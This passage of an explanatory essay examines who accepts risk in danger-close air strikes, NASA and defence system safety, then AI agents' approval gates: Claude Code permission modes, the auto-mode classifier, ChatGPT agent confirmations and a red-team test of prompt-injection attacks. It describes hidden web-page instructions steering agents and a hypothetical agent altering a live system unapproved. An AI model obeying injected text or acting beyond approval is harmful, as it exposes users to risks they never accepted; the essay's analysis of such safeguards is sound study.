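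Harrigian told CBS that the incident had nothing to do with the type of aircraft, but agreed that a crew able to see the strobes would have caught the mistake. He also claimed that crews learned about the pod's limits in training, but according to his own report, their courses did not specifically cover them. The two explanations are compatible. Confusion about positions made the ridge a target, and the check that should have saved the people on it failed because the pod could not detect strobes.

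In December 2014 Lieutenant General Charles Cleveland, the head of Army Special Operations Command, decided to take no action against Anderson or the team sergeant. The command said only that Cleveland had "decided not to relieve" them, though The Washington Times described the decision as clearing them of wrongdoing. The Air Force took administrative action against four members of the crew but held that their mistakes "did not directly cause" the deaths, according to Air Force Times' *4 airmen disciplined after June friendly fire incident in Afghanistan* (2015). The controller lost his combat qualifications.

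Nobody had accepted the risk to the six soldiers on the ridge, because nobody who approved the strike knew they were there.

### How common is friendly fire?

For years the usual estimate of friendly fire's share of all casualties was Shrader's "less than 2 percent." Shrader collected 269 incidents, mostly from the Second World War and Vietnam, using military histories, official records and the memories of people who were there. Aircraft attacking their own ground troops accounted for 99 and artillery for 98. Shrader blamed most of the incidents on human error, such as poor coordination between units, and very few on mechanical failure.

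Shrader's collection of 269 incidents helps explain how friendly fire happens, but it's a weak basis for a percentage because nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded. If the 2 percent figure is right, the United States suffered about 15,000 friendly-fire casualties in the Second World War alone, while Shrader's incidents involve fewer than 4,000 across all the wars he studied.

*Friendly Fire* (Sa'adah, 1992) traces the figure to a book about the First World War by a French general, Alexandre Percin. Percin relied on a 1915 hospital survey in which French guns had caused 2.2 percent of artillery wounds. He thought the true figure was much higher, but used this one because nobody would dispute it. Shrader compared Percin's total with roughly similar figures from Korea and Vietnam. He later told a reporter that his own estimate wasn't "scientifically derived."

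Sa'adah, an Army doctor, preferred casualty surveys, in which investigators take all the casualties from a particular fight and try to establish who caused each wound. James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon, did this almost alone in the Pacific and Burma by keeping a diary of the wounded and later interviewing the survivors. On the island of Bougainville, a team of surgeons and technicians also used X-rays, autopsies and recovered fragments. They autopsied roughly a hundred Allied dead and found that American weapons had killed about a quarter of them.

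Both surveys found a share far higher than 2 percent, as did a large study in Vietnam. Sa'adah counted only the wounds in that study caused by four American weapons that the enemy was unlikely to have. This leaves out grenades and mortars, so the resulting 11 percent is probably too low.

A similar estimate exists for Operation Veritable, an Allied offensive in 1945. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* quotes the historian Dermot Rooney on a Canadian study of fragments removed from casualties, which put the share due to friendly artillery at 7 to 21 percent. Rooney settles on about 15 percent. He took the range from an appendix to another historian's book, so it's best treated as rough.

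| Fighting | How investigators counted | Friendly fire's share of casualties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several wars, mainly the Second World War and Vietnam | 269 incidents from histories, records and memories, plus scattered statistics | "Less than 2 percent" | Shrader |
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 casualties, with diary notes and interviews | 14 percent | Sa'adah |
| Bougainville, 1944 | Nearly 1,800 casualties, with interviews, X-rays, fragments and some autopsies | 12 percent | Sa'adah |
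| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 casualties, counting four American weapons only | 11 percent | Sa'adah |
| Operation Veritable, 1945 | Fragments removed from casualties, counting artillery only | 7 to 21 percent | The Dupuy Institute |

The casualty surveys are better evidence than Shrader's collection, because the investigators looked at ordinary casualties as well as suspicious ones. But three of them come from close fighting in Asia and the Pacific, often in jungle, where soldiers could easily lose sight of one another. A figure of 10 to 15 percent may be about right only for that kind of war.

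### Choosing what to divide by

In Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 107 of 615 American casualties, or 17 percent. *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, an Army training publication from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, argues that this percentage is misleading because the Iraqis inflicted few casualties, which made friendly fire a large share of a small total. It proposes dividing friendly fire casualties by all the casualties that American fire caused, on both sides. With an estimated 20,000 enemy casualties, friendly fire's share falls to about half of 1 percent.

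Sa'adah objected that no army can count the enemy's casualties completely, and that a measure that depends on such a count would always produce dishonest reports. This is a strong objection, but the Center is right that the 17 percent depends heavily on how well the enemy fights, because an army could improve its percentage by losing more soldiers to the enemy.

A commander deciding whether to accept a bomb 300 meters from a platoon needs to know how often attacks at that distance hurt the troops they are meant to help. Neither percentage measures that. The Desert Storm total is especially unhelpful because most of those casualties had nothing to do with air support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) attributes 81 of the 107 casualties to ground units firing on one another and 26 to aircraft.

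Training centers come closer to the right measure because they record what units fire as well as what they hit. In 1986 the research organization RAND studied artillery and mortar fire in 116 mock battles. According to a summary by the Center for Army Lessons Learned, units fired an average of 26.7 missions per battle, excluding smoke and illumination, and 3.6 percent of all missions hit friendly forces. That is about one such mission per battle.

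The missions that hit friendly forces were concentrated in fewer battles than chance would predict. If every mission had carried an independent 3.6 percent chance of hitting friendly forces, about 62 percent of the battles should have included at least one such mission. Only 51 of the 116 did, or 44 percent. Part of the gap may be because some battles had many more missions than others, but skill also mattered. The best units hit their own side in a quarter of their battles, while some units did so in every battle. An average of 3.6 percent would make the worst units look much safer than they were.

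Only one of these studies, done in 1990 at another Army training center, deals with danger-close missions. Artillery and mortars caused 81 percent of the friendly-fire losses there. The Center for Army Lessons Learned attributes this to many small groups moving on foot in poor visibility, and to danger-close missions in support of light infantry. Often nobody was watching where the shells fell. Friendly fire there later dropped by about 40 percent, and observers credited ground commanders with checking more carefully before they cleared fire.

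This suggests that danger-close missions added to the losses, but the summary doesn't give the number of missions or the number of losses they caused. The missions may have been unusually dangerous, or units may have fired a lot of them.

None of these sources gives the number of danger-close missions in combat either. An Air Force spokesman told Air Force Times in 2015 that American aircraft had been involved in 45 friendly-fire incidents in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but did not say how many attacks they had made. Without counts of the attacks that commanders accepted and the casualties that followed, it is impossible to calculate a casualty rate per accepted risk. The records also cannot show whether soldiers at the 0.1 percent distance actually face a risk of one in a thousand.

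Checking that figure would take a lot of data. Suppose 3,000 soldiers had each been at the 0.1 percent line for one attack and none had become a casualty. If the true risk were one in a thousand and the soldiers' outcomes were independent, the chance of seeing no casualties would still be about 5 percent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That record would therefore be barely enough to show, by the usual statistical standard, that the risk was lower than the table's figure.

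The statistics may also be most likely to miss the casualties that commanders knowingly risked, because of how friendly fire is defined. The Army's definition of "fratricide," its word for friendly fire, covers only "unforeseen and unintentional" death or injury. When fragments from a danger-close bomb hit a soldier, the injury is unintentional, but the commander who gave the initials foresaw that it could happen, so a clerk could reasonably leave it out of the count. Shrader also excluded cases in which desperate troops deliberately called fire onto their own position.

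### Accepted risks and mistaken facts

In some of the failures in these records, the person who accepted the risk had taken into account the danger that led to the failure. In the rest, that person was wrong about a basic fact, so their estimate of the risk no longer described the real situation.

| What happened | Did the person deciding take it into account? |
|---|---|
| Cobra: some bombs scattered more than a thousand yards from the target | Yes. Commanders knew how inaccurate heavy bombers were |
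| Cobra, July 24: bombers approached over the American troops | No, by Bradley's account. He expected them to fly along the road |
| Cobra, July 25: bombers approached the same way and again dropped short | Yes. Bradley had seen it happen the day before |
| Cobra: some troops were closer to the road than the agreed 1,200 yards | Apparently not. The plan assumed that they had pulled back |
| Arghandab: the bombs hit six soldiers on the ridge | No. The commander and the controller thought the enemy was there |

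The same kind of accident can belong to either group. The bombers flew over the troops on both days of Cobra, and on both days some of them bombed short. The main change overnight was in what Bradley knew. Human error can also be part of an accepted risk if the person deciding knows that such errors happen and has some idea how often. The airmen warned Bradley that gross bombing errors happen but did not say how often.

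The two groups also call for different remedies. A commander can reduce an estimated risk by moving the troops, choosing another weapon or calling off the attack. A lower threshold also helps, because it brings more attacks to the commander's attention. None of this would have helped at Arghandab, where the people deciding were wrong about who was on the ridge. They needed a reliable way to check positions, and they needed to know what the pod could not detect.

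The clinic's owner could face the same problem. An owner who agrees to lose some bookings for an urgent fix has accepted the damage the database maker warned about. But if the agent has backed up the wrong database by mistake, the clinic could lose every record, and the owner never agreed to that, however clearly the permission was worded.

Mistaken facts clearly cause many of the recorded disasters, but the records can't show that they cause more casualties than the risks commanders knowingly accept. Shrader's incidents are nearly all mistakes. Of the 98 artillery cases, he attributes 32 to poor coordination, 5 to mechanical faults and most of the rest to other errors or unknown causes. But he has no category for shells that landed where the gunners intended and still hurt friendly troops. Such cases do occur. A 1969 Army study of Vietnam that Shrader reprints lists fire too close to friendly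 positions as a separate cause from errors about location. Shrader himself expected armies to go on accepting some friendly casualties, "perhaps the prevalent 5 percent," in exchange for close artillery support.

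## Which commander should accept the risk, and must the people exposed agree?

If an army accepts some casualties from its own weapons in return for close support, someone must decide when the support is worth those casualties. Under the danger-close rule, the supported commander decides. But a lieutenant in the ditch, a battalion commander several kilometers back and a general at headquarters all command the same thirty soldiers, and any of them could in principle give the initials that accept the risk.

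Officers and safety officials have argued for three answers. The first is that the most junior commander at the scene should decide, because that commander can see what is happening and may have no time to ask. The second is that the decision should pass to a more senior officer as the risk grows, because that officer can see the total risk and isn't under fire. The third adds a condition to either of these: the people exposed, or somebody who speaks for them, must agree.

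### The commander on the spot

The case for the junior commander draws on mission command, in which senior officers tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to work out how. Its supporters argue that a battle changes faster than reports can travel, so the person closest to the fighting usually has the freshest information. A general would have to ask the platoon leader how deep the ditch is, whether the machine guns are getting closer and whether the soldiers could crawl away.

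Brady, who commanded a squadron of ground-attack aircraft, makes a similar case about pilots, though without using the term. Controllers often radio a short summary of the attack, called the game plan, before the nine-line brief. Brady once received one that specified which aircraft would attack first, what weapon each would use, the directions they would come from and the interval between them. Brady would have preferred to hear only the type of control, the method of attack and that there were two targets. In Brady's view, the controller should set the necessary restrictions and let the crew choose their own tactics within them.

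Brady admits that, in the worked example, the crew choose nearly the same attack that the rigid plan would have imposed. The gain is that nobody spends time on the radio trying to change the plan. Brady thinks controllers picked up the habit of over-specifying in Iraq and Afghanistan, partly because the rules there required tight control to protect civilians. Brady also thinks over-specifying would be too slow against a stronger enemy.

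This is a good argument for leaving tactics to the people who carry them out, but it doesn't settle who should accept the risk. The crew may not change the restrictions in the example, which include the direction of each aircraft's final run. So the crew can choose its tactics only after somebody on the ground has decided how much danger the attack may pose to friendly troops.

The commander on the spot faces a harder case when the people at risk serve under someone else. Arrol (2021), in *The Counterfire Conundrum*, describes an Army artillery commander planning for counterfire, shooting at enemy guns soon after they fire and before they can move. The shells would climb through airspace that friendly aircraft might be using. Three Army officers had spent a week advising the commander's staff on how to share that airspace safely. The commander then told them that the guns would fire even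 into areas set aside for aircraft, because checking first would take too long: "It's either shoot with some risk or don't shoot at all."

The advisers worried that the senior air commander might respond by taking back control of the division's airspace. Arrol sides with the artillery commander because the commander knew the risk and had a plan to reduce it. But firing without regard to the aircraft shifts most of the risk to friendly forces onto the aircrews, while holding fire leaves all of it with the ground troops. Arrol therefore asks of any acceptable risk, "acceptable to whom and for what?"

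An artillery commander knows a lot about the danger from enemy guns but much less about where a particular pilot is, and the pilot is not under their command. In a danger-close attack, however, the commander who accepts the risk also commands the soldiers who bear it. That is a large part of why a junior officer can reasonably decide.

Arrol describes an exercise in which the 1st Armored Division avoided the problem. Its staff worked out where the artillery duels would probably take place and planned to keep aircraft out of those areas. The Air Force center that controlled the division's airspace then accepted the remaining risk on behalf of the air commander. The gunners could then fire whenever their computers showed no conflict with a restriction, often without a separate check by the center, and they responded much faster than units had in the past. They could act at once because somebody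 entitled to speak for the aircrews had already agreed to a defined class of shots. Arrol reports the faster times but no count of near misses, so the exercise is better evidence of speed than of safety.

### Passing the decision upward

A senior officer can see the combined risk of many platoons' attacks, which no platoon leader can see. Suppose twenty platoons in a division each call for one attack on the same day, each with thirty soldiers at the 0.1 percent line. Each platoon leader accepts about a 3 percent chance of at least one casualty. Across the division, 600 soldiers are exposed, and the chance of at least one casualty is about 45 percent (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰) if their outcomes are independent.

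Under NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), a manager who accepts a safety risk must report it one level up so that the next manager can track the total risk.

It is less obvious that the total should change the decision about any one attack. If each of the twenty was worth its risk, the twenty together were probably worth their combined risk. The total matters more when losses compound, as when a battalion has lost so many soldiers that it can no longer hold its ground. It also matters when a remedy, such as better-guided bombs, is too expensive for one attack but worth buying for hundreds. Both are good reasons for a general to set policy and track the total, but weaker reasons to approve each bomb.

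Seeing the total risk might even make the senior officer bolder, since by Thoma's argument someone who oversees thousands of choices can rely on averages. A general may therefore not be more protective of a soldier than a lieutenant would be.

A more practical reason to ask a superior is that senior people have more options. NASA notes that when one manager has to refer a risk upward, the manager at the next level may be able to handle it because they have more flexibility and authority. The platoon leader can move soldiers deeper into the ditch, but a battalion commander may know that an aircraft with a cannon is ten minutes away, or be able to send another company to attack the machine guns from the side.

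Asking takes time, however, and the platoon is under fire while it waits. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the machine guns cause one casualty every hundred minutes on average, and that reaching the battalion commander takes five minutes. The wait then causes 0.05 casualties on average, while the bomb would cause only 0.03 with the platoon at the 0.1 percent line. So the call isn't worth making, even if the battalion commander is certain to find a perfectly safe alternative.

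At 250 meters the same bomb causes three casualties on average, and waiting still adds 0.05. The call is now worth making if it has a better than 1 in 60 chance of turning up a safe alternative. This is a reason to involve more senior people as the risk grows, even if they are no wiser.

Large risks and urgent situations tend to come together. Hardly any commander would accept a bomb at 250 meters unless the platoon was about to be overrun. If the enemy is causing a casualty every minute, the platoon takes five casualties during the five-minute call, more than the bomb would cause. A rule based only on the size of the risk would send the decision upward just when delay would do the platoon the most harm.

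Commanders far from the fighting are also supposed to be calmer, but they may know less about what is happening. Bradley, a three-star general, approved the bombing at Saint-Lô with the wrong idea of which direction the planes would come from. Arrol suspects that senior leaders are too calm. Arrol thinks American commanders had learned from twenty years of limited wars to put the safety of their forces above nearly everything else, and might hold back in a larger war until they fully understood the threat.

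### Matching rank to risk

The US Army ties the authority to accept risk to rank in its everyday work. Its *ATP 5-19* (2021) covers risk in military operations, and its *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program* (2023) covers risk in administration. Individual commands then publish lists of who may accept which risks. For example, USAG Fort Jackson's *Commander Risk Management and Risk Acceptance Authority* covers military and community events at a training base in South Carolina. The Army has similar rules at Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Cadet Command, which trains officer cadets at universities, published an older version, *Risk Management Worksheet* (2001).

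| Risk that remains | Fort Jackson | Fort Huachuca | Cadet Command, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | Commanding general | Senior commander, a general | "Not Applicable" |
| High | Garrison commander | Garrison commander, or the deputy if the commander is away | Commanding general or deputy |
| Moderate | Garrison directors | Director in charge of the task, with no further delegation | Brigade commander, a colonel |
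| Low | Division and support office chiefs | Director in charge, who may delegate in writing to a supervisor | Battalion commander |

All three lists use much the same words for the levels of risk, but they assign the same level to people of different seniority. The garrison commander decides whether to accept a high risk at the two bases, while a general or the general's deputy decides in Cadet Command. The decision-maker's seniority depends on how the organization has arranged its ranks, and presumably on how much danger it thinks its work can justify. Cadet Command named nobody to accept extremely high risk, which seems to mean that cadets were never to face it. The danger-close rule sets no such limit for combat commanders.

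These lists suit work that people can schedule. Someone planning a parachute display has weeks to find the right signature. Fort Huachuca at least names a deputy in advance to act for an absent commander. If the deputy is also unreachable, the organizers still have no signature, but they can postpone the display, whereas the platoon can't put off dealing with the machine guns.

### The controllers' complaint

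By 2013, senior commanders in Afghanistan had taken much of the discretion over air attacks away from the people at the scene. Air & Space Forces Association's *The JTAC Imperative* (2013) reports that terminal attack controllers there complained that the new rules did more to protect Afghan civilians than to defend American and allied troops. Staff Sergeant Thomas Jenn, who ran the control teams in three eastern provinces, believed that "hundreds of bad guys who should be dead" were alive because of the rules.

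The restrictions followed a long dispute over civilian deaths. In February 2013 President Hamid Karzai had banned Afghan forces from calling for allied air support, after a NATO strike on three insurgent commanders killed ten civilians. Jenn was adamant that a single stray bomb could turn a friendly district over to the Taliban, but he objected to how much weight senior officers gave this compared with the safety of the soldiers on the ground.

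The effect of the rules is hard to tell from the numbers. American aircraft used their weapons nearly 5,000 times in 2011, more than 4,000 times in 2012 and more than 2,000 times in the first eight months of 2013, but air attacks would have fallen anyway because American troops were withdrawing and handing the fighting over to Afghan forces. The controllers complained about insurgents who escaped, and gave no count of soldiers who died waiting for an attack. One of them, Senior Airman Zach Sherwood, described controllers learning "to take that extra five minutes" to assess a target, a delay that could save a family or get a soldier killed, depending on the situation.

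The controllers were right that the rules moved risk toward the troops. But the alternative was to let a squad leader decide how much danger a village should face for the squad's sake, and a squad leader has strong reasons to put the squad first. Arrol's artillery commander was in a similar position regarding the pilots. In both cases, the best reason for involving someone more senior is that the danger falls on people outside the local commander's care. The danger-close rule concerns only the commander's own troops, so the Afghan restrictions provide little evidence about who should decide in that case.

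### Agreement from someone who speaks for the exposed

The US military does require such agreement when it buys equipment. System safety is the branch of engineering concerned with finding hazards in a system and removing or reducing them. The American standard for it is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. The current version is an amended edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

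Engineers first rate each hazard by how bad an accident could be and how likely it is. An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do irreversible and significant harm to the environment or cost at least $10 million. A "remote" accident is one that is unlikely but possible during the life of a single item, such as one truck. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

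| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering for defense programs, the level of risk then determines who may accept it. The program manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer level. Only the component acquisition executive, the top official for buying equipment in a military service, may accept high risks.

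For serious and high risks, a "user representative" must also formally agree before the official accepts the risk. When a service puts new equipment into use, the representative is a command or agency that the service has designated to represent the users. For tests and similar events, it is the command responsible for the people exposed. The representative must be at the same level as the official accepting the risk, so a general needs the agreement of another general or a civilian of similar standing. Otherwise, an official could get agreement from a captain who was in no position to refuse.

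According to Forbes, the requirement exists so that the users, who will face the danger, can block a risk they find unacceptable.

Suppose engineers find that a new truck's brakes could fail on steep hills and kill the driver. If they rate the failure as unlikely but possible in the life of one truck, the risk is serious, and the user representative can block its acceptance. If they rate it as improbable, the risk is medium, and the program manager may accept it alone. The failure would kill the driver in either case, so the user representative's power to block the risk depends on which probability rating the engineers choose. The severity scale is also coarse, since one death, thirty deaths and a $10 million repair bill all count as catastrophic.

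Even when the representative has to agree, the drivers don't sign anything. Their representative is a general who has an interest in keeping them alive but whose command presumably also wants its trucks delivered, and nobody in the process speaks only for the drivers.

Forbes notes that this arrangement covers hazards in the equipment but not the risks of operations, which operational commanders may accept without consulting the people who buy the equipment. So a soldier has a representative who can object to the truck's brakes, but none who can object to the bomb. Lack of time explains this for the platoon in the ditch, but it is a weaker explanation for an attack that officers spend a week planning, when they would have time to consult someone whose only job was to speak for the troops.

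NASA goes further and uses the word "consent." For people it calls risk takers, such as astronauts and pilots, its rule requires their official spokespersons and supervisors to consent formally to the risk on their behalf. The rule doesn't require the astronaut's own consent. For danger to the general public, such as families living near a launch site, the head of the agency consents.

In private spaceflight, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule that included informed consent for the participants themselves, *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, under a 2004 act of Congress. The difference is understandable, since a participant is a member of the public who chooses one trip, while an astronaut has joined an organization that routinely manages risk. Still, the proposed rule shows that regulators can choose to ask for the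 consent of the person exposed.

Asking people for consent works only if you can tell them something definite about the risk. In a study of standards for space missions, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined what informed consent should mean when nobody fully understands the dangers, and where its ethical limits lie. An astronaut on a very long mission can agree to face unknown risks, but that is closer to trusting the space agency than to accepting a risk of a known size.

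### Can soldiers consent?

Doctors treat a patient's consent as valid only if the patient understands the operation and is free to refuse it. The soldiers in the ditch meet neither condition. Most of them won't know how far away the bomb will land, and they can't refuse to be there.

A volunteer did agree to join, knowing that soldiers get killed. That agreement matters, and it distinguishes the volunteer from a conscript, who may never have agreed to anything. But the volunteer may have signed up years earlier, knew nothing about this bomb and can't withdraw now. Like the clinic owner's instruction to keep the system secure, the agreement is too general to cover a particular danger. Enlisting gives commanders the authority to make decisions about a soldier's life, even though the soldier hasn't agreed to each one.

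Another approach is to ask what the soldiers would say if they could be consulted. Many soldiers pinned down by machine guns would probably want the bomb. The question is useful because it makes the commander consider the attack from the position of the soldiers in the ditch. But the commander answers it on their behalf, so they still haven't consented, even if the question helps test the decision. The evidence for such guesses is also biased, because only survivors can report afterward that they would want the bombs just as close another time.

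Asking the soldiers would create a different problem. Suppose there were time for a vote and each of the thirty soldiers had a 95 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agreed would be only 21 percent (0.95³⁰). Soldiers who object can't be excluded from the bomb's risk, so requiring unanimous consent would let one frightened soldier keep the other twenty-nine under fire. A majority vote would avoid that, but it would still expose the outvoted soldiers to a risk they hadn't accepted. Refusing medical treatment mostly affects the patient, while one soldier's refusal would also put the rest of the platoon at risk.

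Soldiers can't be said to consent to a particular danger-close attack in the way that a patient consents to surgery. NASA's spokespersons and the Pentagon's user representatives don't change this, because their agreement is not the agreement of the people exposed. But a representative can refuse a risk on behalf of people who can't refuse it themselves. That is valuable whether or not it counts as consent, and it matters more for soldiers than for astronauts, who can presumably turn down a flight.

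In a danger-close attack, the supported commander wants the machine guns destroyed and is also the only person in a position to object for the platoon's sake. A lieutenant who shares the danger in the ditch is unlikely to accept it lightly, but could also become desperate. A commander a kilometer away doesn't have that reason to be careful, but isn't panicking either.

### The duty to reduce the risk

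An official who could accept a risk just by signing would be tempted to skip measures that take time, effort or money, such as moving troops, waiting for a better weapon or redesigning a brake. Arrol therefore argues that those who accept a risk take on a responsibility to reduce it. In counterfire, the commander who wants to shoot without asking first owes the aircrews a careful airspace plan, rehearsals with the air controllers and constant attention to how the battle is changing. Arrol rejects the old gunners' excuse of "big sky, little bullet," the idea that a shell is so small and the sky so large that gunners can safely ignore aircraft.

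Arrol wants this work to continue until further effort brings too little benefit for the mission. NASA similarly requires anyone accepting a safety risk to find that people have done everything practical to remove or reduce it. How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as practical. Under *NPD 8700.1F*, its general safety policy, NASA improves crew safety where this is practicable "within programmatic constraints," which presumably include money and deadlines. A manager with a tight budget could therefore judge many improvements impractical.

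A Department of Defense standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation." The definition sets no test for that decision, so under the definition alone, a careless official could make a risk acceptable by accepting it. Elsewhere, the standard does require engineers to look for ways to reduce each hazard.

Deadlines are one way to enforce the duty. Forbes describes a 2015 Air Force policy that lets an official accept a newly discovered high risk in aircraft already in use only for a fixed period. During that time, the program manager must find out whether engineers can reduce the risk, what that would cost and how long it would take, then return for another decision. The risk can be accepted for the aircraft's remaining life only if it cannot be reduced further. NASA likewise requires managers to record the assumptions behind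 an acceptance and review them at set intervals.

If accepting a risk means having to reduce it, the person who accepts it should control the means of reducing it, so rank alone can't settle who that should be. The lieutenant should answer for whether the platoon is lower in the ditch, because the lieutenant can get it there. But the lieutenant can't buy better bombs or send the right aircraft, and it would be unfair to treat the lieutenant's initials as covering a general's failure to do so. A single attack can therefore involve risks that different people should have reduced, even if only one of them can approve the bomb.

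### A named person who can refuse

People who disagree about rank and consent still largely agree that the decision should be made by one identifiable person who knows what the risk is and can refuse it.

NASA explicitly requires a single individual, not a committee, to accept each risk. A manager may delegate much of the work but remains accountable for the decision.

NASA's manager signs a form that sets out the case for accepting the risk and the assumptions behind that case. A specialist in engineering, safety or health must also judge whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk and whether the risk is acceptable. If the specialist disagrees on any of these, the decision goes one level up. The lieutenant has no time for a form, but needs to hear more than "danger close" to know the risk. Stating the distance and the estimated Pi would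 take only a few seconds.

An official who may refuse a risk may still be unable to prevent it. Under the Air Force's 2015 policy, as Forbes explains it, the acquisition executive may decline to accept a high risk in a fleet of aircraft, and the user representative may block the acceptance. But only the operational commanders who use the aircraft can ground them, each for their own part of the fleet, and any of them may accept the risk and keep flying. A refusal higher up therefore passes the decision to someone closer to the crews, the opposite of what one would expect from the Army's lists.

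The same policy also let acceptance happen without a decision. When a program manager discovered a high risk that nobody had accepted, the manager had 24 hours to notify the acquisition executive and the user representative. The notice started a period, typically several days, during which the risk counted as accepted unless one of them objected. This meant the Air Force didn't have to ground the fleet at once. But a general who was traveling and hadn't read the notice would count as having accepted the risk. None of the three positions supports that, because the general named in the policy can't refuse a risk he or she doesn't know about.

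## Whom do today's AI agents ask before a dangerous action?

An AI agent's maker decides when the agent must stop and ask for approval, usually from its user. During 2026, Anthropic began to remove users from most of these decisions. In its coding agent, a second AI model now reviews many of the actions that users once had to approve, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other apps.

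### A coding agent

Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Each session's permission mode determines what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists six main modes, and the table leaves out some exceptions.

| Mode | What goes ahead without a question | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading | The agent asks the user |
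| Accept edits | Also changing and deleting files in the project folder | The agent asks the user |
| Plan | Research for a proposed plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Reading, edits in the project folder, and whatever the second model passes | The second model blocks them |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting critical folders, still bring a question or a refusal |

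Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call the usual design an approval gate. Software blocks actions the rules forbid, allows those they permit, and sends the rest to a human. The rules depend on whether the action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. They warn that people who are asked too often approve by reflex, but that asking too rarely lets irreversible damage happen.

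In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether to approve actions that the user used to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers from August 14, partly because users were approving 97 percent of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in bypass mode, which skips the prompts. Auto mode has since become the default for ordinary terminal sessions on every plan.

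Suppose a programmer asks the agent to free up space, and the agent decides to delete many files from the company's cloud storage. Claude Code first checks whether the user has set a rule for that command. If no rule applies and the action goes beyond reading or editing inside the project folder, the command goes to the second model, called the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletions in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. The agent is told which rule it broke and usually looks for a safer route or asks the user to approve. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

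The user can clear many of these blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but Anthropic requires the message to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite the code's shared history, because the user hasn't said which branch. An approval normally covers one action. For a few dangers, such as sending secrets outside the company, the classifier is meant to keep blocking the action even if the user approves it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

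This is a fairly demanding standard for a conversation. It resembles the danger-close brief, which gives the pilot the troops' distance and direction as well as the commander's initials. But the standard doesn't require the user to know how likely the damage is or who else it would harm.

The classifier may not have the warning about scrambled records either. When Claude Code runs the review itself, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic removes that material so that hostile text can't manipulate the classifier. The clinic's agent found the warning in an online notice, so a classifier working this way would review the fix without it, unless someone had set up the software to pass it along.

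It would probably block the fix anyway, because the fix changes a live system. With the owner asleep and no way to ask, the repeated blocks would not stop the session. The agent would carry on with other work, and the flaw in the server would remain.

In organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions still start in Manual mode by default, so the agent asks the user more often. The user can usually switch to auto or bypass mode afterward, and patients have no say in the switch.

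The agent asks whoever is running the session. A programmer working alone on a personal project bears most of the risk themselves. At a company, the same programmer may be approving a change to a database that thousands of customers depend on, and those customers lose if it goes wrong. An employer can partly address this by turning off auto mode or forbidding particular commands for everyone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

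### An agent that shops and sends email

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, could browse websites, fill in forms and buy things for its user. The launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, said the agent would ask the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase. For certain tasks, including sending email, the user had to watch the agent work. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers.

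When an AI agent asks a shopper to confirm a purchase, the shopper is usually the person who would pay for a mistake. The shopper also tends to know what they are approving, because most people understand an item and a price better than a line of shell commands. Purchase confirmations may therefore be the closest that ordinary agents come to having the person who bears a risk properly accept it. An email can harm someone other than the user who approved it, for example if the agent attaches the wrong file and sends a colleague's medical details to a client.

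Anthropic's newer approach, auto mode, also moves some of these decisions away from the user. New sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans were due to start in this mode from late October 2026. When Claude Code controls a web browser in auto mode, a classifier lets it visit an address the user named but blocks actions that could send login details or page contents to another site.

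Browsing also exposes agents to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, hoping an agent will follow them. That person is not one of the agent's principals. If the agent obeys, it exposes the user to a risk chosen by a stranger, and any confirmation the user gave earlier for their own task does not cover that risk.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this. The testers made ten attempts at each of 72 attacks that could have led to fraud or stolen data in real life. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models themselves. OpenAI's automatic review made a bigger difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19 percent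 with full access to just under 6 percent. The test used a specially built browser connection without either company's own browser safeguards, so its rates don't describe the consumer products as sold.

### An agent at a research facility

Universities share large computers among many scientists, and an agent that misuses one can waste other people's time on the machine as well as its own user's. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets scientists use AI agents on such computers. An agent works under the scientist's account and has no privileges that the scientist lacks. When it submits a job, the records list the scientist as the submitter.

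The designers describe three levels of independence. At "assist," the agent proposes changes and the scientist makes them. At "approve," the agent makes changes itself but must ask before the riskier ones. At "autopilot," it never asks. The system runs at "approve," which lets the agent read anything it needs and edit files in the scientist's project folders without asking.

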